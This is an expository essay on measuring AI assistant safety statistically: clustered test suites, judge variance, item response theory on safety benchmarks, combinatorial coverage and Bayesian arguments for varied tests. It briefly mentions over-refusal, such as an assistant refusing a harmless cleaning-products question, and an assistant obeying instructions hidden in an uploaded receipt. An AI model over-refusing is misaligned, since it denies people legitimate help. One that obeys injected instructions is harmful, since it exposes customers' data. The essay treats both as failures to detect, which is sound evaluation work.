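Suppose the assistant's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 overall and ρ is again 0.1. Perhaps about 1 template in 100 elicits harm in 10% of its versions and the other templates never do. Or perhaps the templates' harm rates vary smoothly over many orders of magnitude, following a beta distribution. This second possibility leads to the *beta-binomial* model, which Kaur recommends for clustered tests. The two cases have the same harm rate and the same ρ, yet they give different probabilities of passing every test:

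| Suite | If all tests were independent | A few weak templates | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 10 versions each | 37% | 52% | 50% |
| 50 templates, 1,000 versions each | practically 0 | 61% | 12% |

If the harm comes from a few weak templates, a set of 50 templates will miss all of them 61% of the time, and writing more versions of those 50 does not lower that chance. Calculating from the effective sample size of 496 also gives 61%. In the beta-binomial model, extra versions detect templates with lower and lower harm rates, so the suite of 50,000 is the better of the two, but it is equivalent to only about 2,150 independent tests.

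The developer doesn't know which of these patterns is true. Under either, clustering makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass, and Kaur shows that this holds whenever ρ is above zero. A developer who reports an upper bound on the harm rate from clustered tests should therefore calculate it with a model of the clusters, rather than put 496 into the rule of three as if it were a real count of tests.

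### Deciding what counts as one test

Kaur uses the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023, to show how easily these counts are confused. Anthropic gave the model 328 held-out prompts and compared its responses with a fixed refusal. In four cases, the model's response was judged more harmful than the refusal. If the prompt is the unit, this is 4 failures in 328, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

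But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A claim about deployment needs the share of *responses* that do harm, since responses are what users receive, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Responses to the same prompt are therefore correlated, and treating the 1,640 as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

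More responses to the same prompts would not have made the average much more precise. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of each answer. Sampling *K* answers per question shrinks only the second part, in proportion to 1/*K*. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to every question cuts the total variance by a third, six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against counting each answer as a separate question, because doing so would make the standard error wrong.

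The design effect is also limited because it accounts for only one kind of grouping. Suppose the shop repeats its 500 requests in nine new settings, such as with the tools on, in Spanish, or at the twentieth message. That produces 500 clusters of ten, just as if a script had written nine more versions of each request in the original setting. With the same ρ, the formula gives the same result for both plans. To see what the new settings contribute, the developer needs to separate the error due to requests from the error due to settings.

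### Splitting the error by source

*Generalizability theory* divides measurement error among sources such as test items, raters and testing occasions, so that test designers can see which source to work on (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). Older test theory puts all measurement error into a single term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory for educational and psychological tests in 1972, and Robert Brennan published a book on it in 2001.

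Suppose the shop wants to know whether its new assistant is safer than the old one. The developer runs both on the same *n*ᵢ items (requests) in the same *n*ₛ settings. If a request is difficult for every system, it lowers both scores and cancels out of the comparison. A request that happens to be difficult for only one of the systems does not cancel, and neither does a setting that suits only one of them. Generalizability theory calls these effects *interactions*. The error variance of each system's score, for the purpose of comparing it with others, is

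error = σ²(model × item)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(model × setting)/*n*ₛ + σ²(residual)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₛ).

The residual is the variance that the other two terms don't explain, including the randomness of single answers. For example, the three variances might be 40, 2 and 60 on a test marked out of 100.

| Items | Settings | Tests | Model × item | Model × setting | Residual | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
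| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

Increasing the suite from 100 items to 1,000 reduces the error from 3.0 to 2.1. Running the original 100 items in four settings reduces it to 1.05, with fewer than half as many tests. In a single setting, the error would stay above 2.0 even with a million items. Differences between settings are by far the smallest of the three sources of error in this example, but they account for nearly all the error in the 1,000-item suite because adding items has reduced the other two.

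The same formula can be used to divide a fixed number of tests between items and settings. The residual part depends only on the total number of tests. The sum of the other two parts is smallest when the ratio of items to settings equals the ratio of their variances, here 40 to 2, or 20 to 1. With 400 tests, that means about 90 items in four or five settings. A developer who has 100 items and ten settings should add items next. The rule assumes that every test takes the same effort. If a new setting takes a week to build, the best ratio of items to settings is higher.

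### The item-count ceiling

The algebra is the same for judges as for settings, and the best measurements of this ceiling come from work on judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied how finely a test can separate systems when a language model marks the answers. The main experiment covered 42 systems, made by running each of 14 models with three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public collections of open-ended tasks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand assembled. These tests measure the general quality of answers, not safety.

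On MT-Bench, real differences between the systems had a variance of 0.044, less than 5% of the total. The system × item variance was 0.286 and the three-way system × item × judge variance was 0.267. Anand's other figures imply a system × judge variance of about 0.03, which reflects judges favouring different systems. With thirty items and one judge, the system × item part falls to 0.286/30, or just under 0.01, while the system × judge part stays at about 0.03 and is then the larger of the two.

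Anand measures reliability as the variance of real differences between systems divided by that variance plus the error. By convention, 0.8 is good enough. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every part of the error vanishes except the system × judge part, so reliability can never exceed

σ²(system)/[σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)].

This ceiling was 0.600 for MT-Bench, 0.706 and 0.792 for the other two public collections, and 0.746 for Anand's own set. On these central estimates, no number of items would have been enough to reach 0.8 on any of the four. Anand is less sure about Arena-Hard, because its estimate of 0.792 comes from only 17 items and there is a 41% chance that the true ceiling is above 0.8.

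The ceiling depends on which judges the experimenter uses. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of one judge served through a different provider. With only the six current models, the ceilings rose to between 0.798 and 0.929, and three of the four collections passed the 0.8 threshold. MT-Bench still fell just short with a single judge, and needed five judges to reach 0.8 with thirty items. A tester would choose these six models today, so their figures are the better guide to current practice.

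Near the ceiling, the number of items needed with a single judge rises steeply. Anand reran the MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own instructions, 1 to 10 scale and reference answers. To reach a reliability of 0.75, a tester could use two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. Reaching 0.78 took three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209. No number of items was enough to reach 0.80 with one judge.

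Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, helped more than adding judges. When Anand tried this, the judges barely disagreed about the systems, and the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986. The final analysis included only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling for scores from the nine-judge panel. The comparisons introduced a different error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Adding items doesn't remove that error either, but showing each pair in both orders does.

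A second copy of the same judge adds almost nothing. In Anand's panel, the two copies disagreed with each other only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did. Adding different judges also has a limit, since they may agree with one another and be wrong. On SummEval, an older collection of expert-rated, machine-written summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.596 to 0.710.

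### How larger suites produce false precision

A developer who ignores variation between settings and judges will report error bars that are too narrow, and a larger suite makes this worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed this with 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Three judges scored each contest with five wordings of the instructions, and Messing took the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. A 95% interval calculated from one judge and one wording contained the true value about 95% of the time with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording, which differed from the average over all fifteen combinations.

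Messing also applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, using 141 responses from four models. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge added 12.4%. Differences between responses within each hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions cut the standard error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

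In this decomposition, the wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect on average, accounting for less than 0.5% of the variance. That seems to conflict with the swings of up to 24 percentage points in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, which used a single judge for its main experiment. The difference may partly be because a rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, an effect that is hidden when results are averaged over judges. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and 94% of the AILuminate responses were safe, which leaves few borderline cases for a rewording to change. A developer therefore can't assume that variance components from someone else's test apply to their own.

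Messing advises running a small pilot in which every item is run in every setting and scored by every judge, estimating the variance components from it, and then deciding what to add more of. The pilot needs enough settings, because a variance estimated from three or four is little better than a guess. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, Gringras (2026) found a composite reliability of 0.251 across four safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

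### Absolute rates

The error formula above suits a comparison between systems, but the shop has promised that harm will occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Errors shared by both assistants don't cancel when estimating that rate. If the developer happens to choose an easy setting, both assistants look safer than they are. The comparison between them may still hold, but the estimated harm rate will be too low. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute reliability, and its absolute error includes every component of variance.

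In the same example, suppose items differ in overall difficulty with a variance of 200, and settings with a variance of 10. For an absolute score, the developer has to add 200/*n*ᵢ + 10/*n*ₛ to the error variance. This raises it from 3.0 to 15 for 100 items in one setting, from 2.1 to 12.3 for 1,000 items in one setting, and from 1.05 to 5.55 for 100 items in four settings. The increase is largest for the single-setting suites because their error includes the full variance of 10 between settings.

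Experiments with judges show the same contrast between absolute scores and comparisons. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, DeepSeek V3's harm rate changed most when the wording of the judge's prompt changed, but it remained the least safe of the six systems tested, and MiniMax M2 remained the safest. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.89 across all pairs of wordings. Systems with similar scores were ranked less consistently. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two of the wordings in 84% of the resampled datasets. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) likewise finds that differences in judges' strictness add to the variance of absolute safety scores but cancel when the same judge scores both systems being compared.

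Comparisons between systems are also more precise when every system answers the same prompts, because the systems tend to do badly on the same ones, and analysing the differences prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies the design effect when it compares groups of prompts but not when it compares models, because there it would have increased the variance estimate when the shared prompts call for a decrease.

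Tests that are good for comparing systems can be unsuitable for estimating a failure rate. Anand built the fourth collection by trying out 71 items and keeping the 38 on which systems differed most. Under the nine-judge panel, its ceiling was higher than those of MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. But as Anand says, these items don't represent any particular population of tasks, so the share a system fails would mean nothing to a customer.

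### Worst cases and missing settings

Generalizability theory treats the tested settings as a sample from a larger universe and describes the error in estimating an average over that universe. If the shop's customers will only use four settings and the developer tests all four, there is no error from sampling settings. The developer can weight each setting by its share of traffic and should spend any further money on items. The formula needs a term for settings only when the tested ones stand in for untested ones, as four languages might stand in for forty.

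If the shop has promised that harm will stay below the limit in *every* setting, an average over settings is the wrong quantity. Suppose there are 20 settings and the assistant is unsafe in just one of them, with a harm rate of 5%. A developer who picks four settings at random has an 80% chance of leaving out the unsafe one, however many tests each gets. Testing all 20 settings avoids this, but spreading 400 tests over them leaves 20 for each, and the assistant would pass all 20 tests in the unsafe setting 36% of the time. With 100 tests in each setting, it would do so only 0.6% of the time. A claim about the worst case therefore requires testing every setting on the list, with enough tests in each.

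The error formula estimates the variance between settings from those in the pilot, so it doesn't account for a setting that nobody thought of. If the developer tried English, Spanish and French, the variance may be small and the interval narrow, but neither will show that the assistant follows instructions hidden in an uploaded receipt. Survey researchers call this *coverage error*. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. Adding more items, or more settings of the kinds already included, makes such an estimate more precise but no more complete.

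### When more cases are the better purchase

Extra cases can still be useful. Messing analyzed MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge because it has an answer key. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for under 3%. Adding questions was the best use of the budget until the pool of 200 ran out. After that, averaging over different wordings of the prompt continued to reduce the error, eventually to about half of what it would have been with one wording. Asking every question three times was the worst plan, with 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best one.

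Extra cases also help when they are genuinely new. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* checked the votes from Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts and hardly any prompt recurs, and found that allowing for clusters made practically no difference to the standard errors. In a collection like that, 5,000 cases give about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. The shop could get closer to this by taking requests from past customer conversations instead of filling in templates.

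Testers should usually add both items and judges as their budget grows. In Anand's calculations for MT-Bench, the best use of 120 judgments was 30 items with four judges each, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten judges each. Repeating a judgment was not worthwhile at any budget Anand examined. Testers who repeat judgments should check that each repeat produces a new response, since 99.8% of Anand's repeats were at first stored copies of the original response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

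Only a large number of tests can reliably detect a rare harm in a setting the shop already knows about. If the assistant discloses an address in 1 of every 2,000 conversations when its tools are on, 100 tests with the tools on will miss this 95% of the time. Adding Spanish or French as test languages won't help if the fault is unrelated to language. The developer needs thousands of tests in that one setting, written from as many separate templates as possible.

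## What counts as a separate dimension of safety

A dimension can be a condition that the tester varies, such as language when the shop's developer adds Spanish to the test suite. Psychometricians, who study tests of human abilities, also use the word for a trait that they infer from patterns in the scores, such as verbal ability. The number of conditions need not match the number of traits. If the models that refuse harmful requests most reliably in English are also the most reliable in Spanish, tests in the two languages measure one trait, even though the languages are separate conditions. A suite of single English messages can measure several traits if some requests test whether a model declines to help and others test whether it knows the dangerous answer at all.

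A trait in this sense is a pattern of differences among systems. The developer can vary the language while testing only one assistant, but needs results from many models to estimate a trait. A weakness that every model shares equally creates no differences, so no trait will reveal it.

### Inferring a trait from test results

*Item response theory* starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test item, recording who passed what. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

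P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's level of the trait and *b* is the item's difficulty, the level at which a model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, controls how sharply the pass rate rises around that level. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with θ at 0, 1 and 2 pass it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same models pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a single result is much less useful for telling them apart.

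θ, *a* and *b* are not observed directly, so software estimates them by searching for the values that best explain the whole table, usually with a constraint that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. To find out whether one trait is enough, researchers can hide some of the results, fit one version with a single θ per model and another with several, and see which predicts the hidden results better.

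### Several traits under one heading

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models to 5,255 items across eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate trait for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the eight benchmark traits. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The statistical criteria differ on whether there are two underlying traits or three, but they clearly reject a single trait.

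Four of the benchmarks formed a trait that the paper calls refusal strictness. Models' scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with their scores on a similar set, SORRY-Bench. Models that did well on these two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests are harmless but look harmful, and a refusal counts as a failure. An assistant that refused everything would pass all 500 of the shop's harmful requests, but it would also turn away a customer who asks which cleaning products must never be mixed. Averaging all eight scores hides this trade-off and gives extra weight to anything that several of the benchmarks measure.

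The other two traits are harder to interpret. The paper calls one of them truthfulness, but it combines TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse. The third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with a set of health questions. The groupings also coincide with the scoring methods. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group, text matching scores both in the contextual-harm group, and the truthfulness pair uses a classifier and a text-similarity model. The three traits could therefore partly reflect differences in scoring rather than differences in safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the statistical pattern, not as validated traits.

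There is other evidence that scoring methods can have this effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They set aside eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. If two of the remaining benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally did. Among safety benchmarks that shared the label refusal, bias or safety detection, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative.

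In a study of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of format was about twice that of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between language-model judges and all other formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

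They also tested whether one trait could replace two. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them first from one shared trait, then from a separate trait for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a random failure. Among pairs with the same label, using separate traits improved accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points for capability benchmarks and 3.2 points for safety benchmarks.

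The improvement was 6.2 points when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. Refusal and over-refusal could still be opposite ends of a single scale, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them. They would look like two traits in this test because the shared trait could not raise a model's score on one benchmark while lowering it on the other.

An individual benchmark can also have the wrong label. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that don't give enough information to choose between the people they describe. A biased model will pick the person who fits a stereotype, but a model that reasons badly may pick the same person. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when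 they release a model.

Two safety benchmarks for "bias" or "refusal" may agree only weakly even when both are well made. Each term may cover several behaviours that have little to do with one another, and the benchmarks may measure different ones.

### Refusal and memorisation in HarmBench

The same problem can arise within a single benchmark. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results of 81 models on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets seemed to measure this tendency, but almost every model passed almost every item on three of them. That left HarmBench, with 398 usable items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that set the request in a longer context, and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

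The best model with a single trait assigned the hidden results a probability of about 72% on average (a geometric mean, calculated from the paper's log-loss). A model with a separate trait for each type of item assigned them about 77% and predicted better in all five random splits of the data. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603.

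Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items differ from the others because they depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics will pass the item even if it tries to comply. The shop's first 500 tests had a similar flaw. The account tools were switched off, so the assistant had no home addresses to disclose and would have passed the tests that requested them even if it had tried to comply.

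Without the copyright items, the advantage of separate traits was much smaller. Treating direct and contextual requests as two traits raised the average probability from about 75% to 76%. The improvement appeared in every division of the data, but Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that these are two distinct kinds of refusal. The smaller advantage may also explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could treat HarmBench as a single trait, since they analysed 296 items, about the number left when the copyright requests are removed.

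Mixing types of item in one score can mislead someone who compares developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, 13 items still favoured one developer's models, but only one item did when they matched the models separately within each type. Much of the first result may therefore come from combining unlike items rather than from differences in safety training. However, matching on a narrower trait can also hide real differences between developers, and the comparison involved only 32 models.

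### Items that add little to the score

Item response theory can also help identify items that a suite could lose. The information an item gives about a model's trait, θ, is *a*²P(1 − P), where *a* is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing. For a model with a θ of 1, an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 gives information of 1.0. A model with a θ of 4 passes the same item 99.8% of the time, so the information is only 0.01. It would take about a hundred such items to learn as much about the second model as one item provides about the first.

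Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to build a 25-item test for each of their three traits, with less than 2% of the original items. On models not used to choose the items, the short tests gave rankings similar to those from the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, shortened six benchmarks by choosing each item based on the model's previous answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six items chosen this way gave a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. Careful selection mattered mainly for very short tests, since 38 random items reached 0.93. On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 selected ones.

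If a few randomly chosen items reproduce a ranking, the thousands of others add little to that ranking, but they can still expose particular failures. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, so a test of six items leaves out nearly all of them. Suppose 81 of 82 models refuse a certain request and the remaining one gives working instructions for a poison. Removing that item would barely change the ranking, but its result may be the most important one in the suite for the developer of the model that failed. The shop could use a short test to choose between two suppliers' models, and should keep the long one to look for faults in the model it chooses.

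A short test can also become outdated. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. An item that separates this year's models may not separate next year's, because all of them may pass it.

### Traits and behaviour in use

A trait that separates models statistically may not predict harm in deployment. Copyright was the most distinct trait in HarmBench, but the shop's customers will hardly ever ask for song lyrics. Conversely, a weakness common to all models could affect customers every day without appearing as a trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which the models did not differ, which makes sense for comparing models. But if every model follows instructions hidden in a receipt, the items that show this would be removed.

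Trait estimates are also relative to a group of models. A θ of 2 places the assistant well above the group's average, but it doesn't show whether the assistant meets the shop's promise of harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. To link θ to a rate of harm, someone would have to compare the trait scores of many deployed systems with the harm each later caused. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that safety evaluators have barely begun to gather such evidence, and that their own short tests reproduce benchmark scores but don't show that those scores predict safety in deployment.

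Even if two behaviours are correlated in existing models, testing one may not show how a new system will behave on the other. Suppose models that protect private data also tend to refuse fraudulent refunds. A shop that trains its own assistant to be generous with refunds could break that correlation, so the developer still has to test both behaviours.

### The cost of combining conditions

The number of tests needed grows quickly if the developer wants to cover every combination of conditions. Suppose the shop varies language, format, tool access, length of conversation and type of harm, with four levels of each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running 5,000 tests would cover each combination about five times, and five clean tests cannot rule out a harm rate of 45% in that combination at the usual 95% level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take about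 three million tests, all of them clean. A sixth dimension with four levels would quadruple that number.

Software engineers often settle for covering every *pair* of levels. The simplest case has three conditions with two levels each, where four tests can do the work of eight:

| Test | Language | Account tools | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Off | No |
| 2 | English | On | Yes |
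| 3 | Spanish | Off | Yes |
| 4 | Spanish | On | No |

Every pair appears in the table, including Spanish with tools on, Spanish with an attachment, and tools on with an attachment. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a table with the same structure for operating systems, processors and network protocols. A set of tests like this is called a *covering array*, and it is the most common kind of test suite in this field according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). *ASTRAL* (2025) proposes covering arrays for safety tests that combine types of harm with writing styles and persuasion techniques.

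The shop's five dimensions form ten pairs, and each pair of dimensions has 16 possible pairs of levels, for 160 pairs of levels in all. Each test covers ten of these, so the developer needs at least 16 tests, and a standard construction covers them all in exactly 16. Covering every combination of levels from any three dimensions takes 64 tests.

The four-test table never combines Spanish, tools and an attachment. If the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a Spanish receipt only when its tools are on, it can still pass all four tests. The same happens on a larger scale with the 16 combinations. The next table shows how many of 5,000 tests would meet the conditions for a failure, depending on how many particular levels must occur together.

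| Levels needed for the failure | Tests spread over all 1,024 combinations | Tests concentrated on 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | about 312 | about 312 |
| 3 | about 78 | about 312 with probability 1/4, otherwise none |
| 5 | about 5 | about 312 with probability 1/64, otherwise none |

Concentrating the tests on 16 set-ups is no better at finding failures that need only one or two levels, and it usually misses those that need more. But the developer has fewer set-ups to build, which saves a lot of work if each one requires a translator, a mock customer account and a long scripted conversation. If a script can assemble any combination without extra work, the developer should spread the tests over all 1,024.

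How much pairwise testing misses depends on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Even for ordinary software, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing all pairs is not enough. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing neural networks, notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few interacting conditions.

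This assumption may be less reliable for neural networks. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models on 1,500 questions about pictures, distorting the picture, the wording or both. It used five kinds of distortion for pictures and five for wording, each at four strengths, which makes 400 combinations. One model answered correctly with either a slightly blurred picture or misread characters in the question, but changed its answer from black to brown with both. The two Qwen models in the study failed under at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each distortion alone.

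Covering all pairs of the four factors (the kind and strength of each distortion) took 25 tests per question and found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests. The study measured correct answers, not safety, and its failures were spread thinly over many questions, with fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failing. Wan and Wang found the most affected questions, about 80%, by starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models. The shop could similarly record which combinations made its old assistant fail and try those first on the new one.

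## Whether varied tests support a claim better than repeated ones

A new test setting usually takes more work to build than another request in an old one, so the shop's developer needs to know whether a pass in the new setting is stronger evidence. Many philosophers of science would expect it to be. According to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more diverse results confirm a hypothesis more strongly, all else being equal.

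The usual argument for varied tests is that they rule out more rival explanations. Suppose an AI assistant passes 50 tests of whether it refuses harmful requests in English. It may be safe, it may refuse only in English, or the judge scoring its responses may pass everything. Another English request cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a Spanish request would test the second, and having a person read the logs would test the third. Variety helps only if it distinguishes between explanations that are plausible enough to take seriously.

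### Bayesian models of variety

Some philosophers claimed to have proved the thesis, but Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann later found exceptions using a probability model, set out in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The model contains a hypothesis, a testable consequence of it, a report on whether the consequence holds, and a source that may or may not be reliable. In the shop example, the hypothesis might be that the assistant is safe, the consequence that it refuses harmful requests in Spanish, and the source a judge that reports a pass. Two reports can concern different consequences, such as refusing harmful requests in Spanish and refusing those with an attachment. They can also come from sources whose errors are unrelated, such as two judges built in different ways.

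Bovens and Hartmann assumed that an unreliable source gives its reports at random. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report one time in five. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true. Starting from even odds, two positive reports from the same source raise the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, but two from independent sources raise it only to 71%. The same source raises it more because an unreliable source would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so getting two is evidence that the source is reliable.

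François Claveau objected to this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). A judge that never checks outgoing e-mails will miss a disclosed address every time, so two of its verdicts share the same error. Claveau therefore gave each unreliable source a fixed bias towards either positive or negative reports. With that change, two positive reports from the same source in the example give only 61%, less than the independent sources give. Claveau still found exceptions to the thesis for partly independent sources, but only if each had at least an 82% chance of being unreliable, suggesting that the thesis might hold for reasonably trustworthy sources.

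Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* found that varied tests do not always support a claim better than repeated ones. Their model keeps the fixed biases from Claveau's earlier model but restores the testable consequences it had left out. In the new model, replacing one shared source with two independent ones always strengthens the support for the hypothesis. Testing two different consequences instead of the same one twice sometimes weakens that support, even if the sources are independent.

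### A case where repetition gives more support

One of their numerical examples can be applied to the shop. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is generally careless with private data. A careless assistant has a 25% chance of disclosing addresses in any particular setting, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Two independent testers each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and a reliable tester always reports correctly. An unreliable tester has a 25% chance of being biased towards reporting a disclosure and a 75% chance of being biased towards reporting none.

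Both testers report a disclosure. The developer can work out what this shows as follows:

1. If a setting really does disclose addresses, a tester reports it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If it doesn't, the tester reports a disclosure anyway with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
2. Suppose both testers checked the Spanish setting. If the assistant is careless, the probability of two reports is 0.25 × 0.625² + 0.75 × 0.125², or about 0.109. If it is careful, the probability is 0.01 × 0.625² + 0.99 × 0.125², or about 0.019.
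3. Suppose instead that one tester checked Spanish and the other checked attachments. If the assistant is careless, each tester reports a disclosure with probability 0.25 × 0.625 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.25, so both do with probability 0.0625. If it is careful, each does with probability 0.13, and both with probability 0.0169.
4. By Bayes' rule, the two reports about Spanish raise the probability that the assistant is careless to 85%. The reports about different settings raise it only to 79%.

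After the first report, there is a 43% chance that the assistant discloses addresses in the Spanish setting, but only a 17% chance that it does so in the attachment setting, because even a careless assistant protects addresses in most settings. A second report about Spanish is therefore fairly credible, while one about attachments is more likely to come from a biased tester. Two reports about Spanish raise the chance of a real disclosure there to 79%, and a real disclosure is strong evidence of carelessness. After the two reports about different settings, the chance of a real disclosure is only 50% in each setting.

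A second positive report can lower confidence if it comes from the same source as the first. In another example from Claveau and Grenier, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and its first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report, about a different consequence of the hypothesis, lowers it to 67%. Each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so a biased source becomes a better explanation of the two reports, just as a blind judge became the best explanation of a very long clean run.

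These examples concern signs of trouble that seldom appear even when the trouble is real. Passed safety tests are different, because a safe assistant passes nearly all of them and an unsafe one passes many. Let *p* be the probability that the consequence holds if the hypothesis is true, and *q* the probability that it holds if the hypothesis is false. Testing the same consequence twice can beat testing two fully independent ones only if *p* + *q* is less than 1. Suppose a safe assistant has a 99% chance of refusing harmful requests in any given setting and an unsafe one has a 50% chance. Then *p* + *q* is 1.49, and new settings give more support. If each judge has an 80% chance of working and otherwise passes everything, the model gives these results from even odds:

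| Two passes | Probability that the assistant is safe |
|---|---|
| Same setting, same judge | 62% |
| Same setting, different judges | 66% |
| Different settings, same judge | 71% |
| Different settings, different judges | 73% |

The second pass in the first row adds no evidence, because in this model the assistant either always refuses in a given setting or never does. Language models sample their answers, so repeating a real test would add a little evidence. Even so, the developer should change the setting after a clean run. If someone reports a surprising failure, though, a different tester should first check the same setting.

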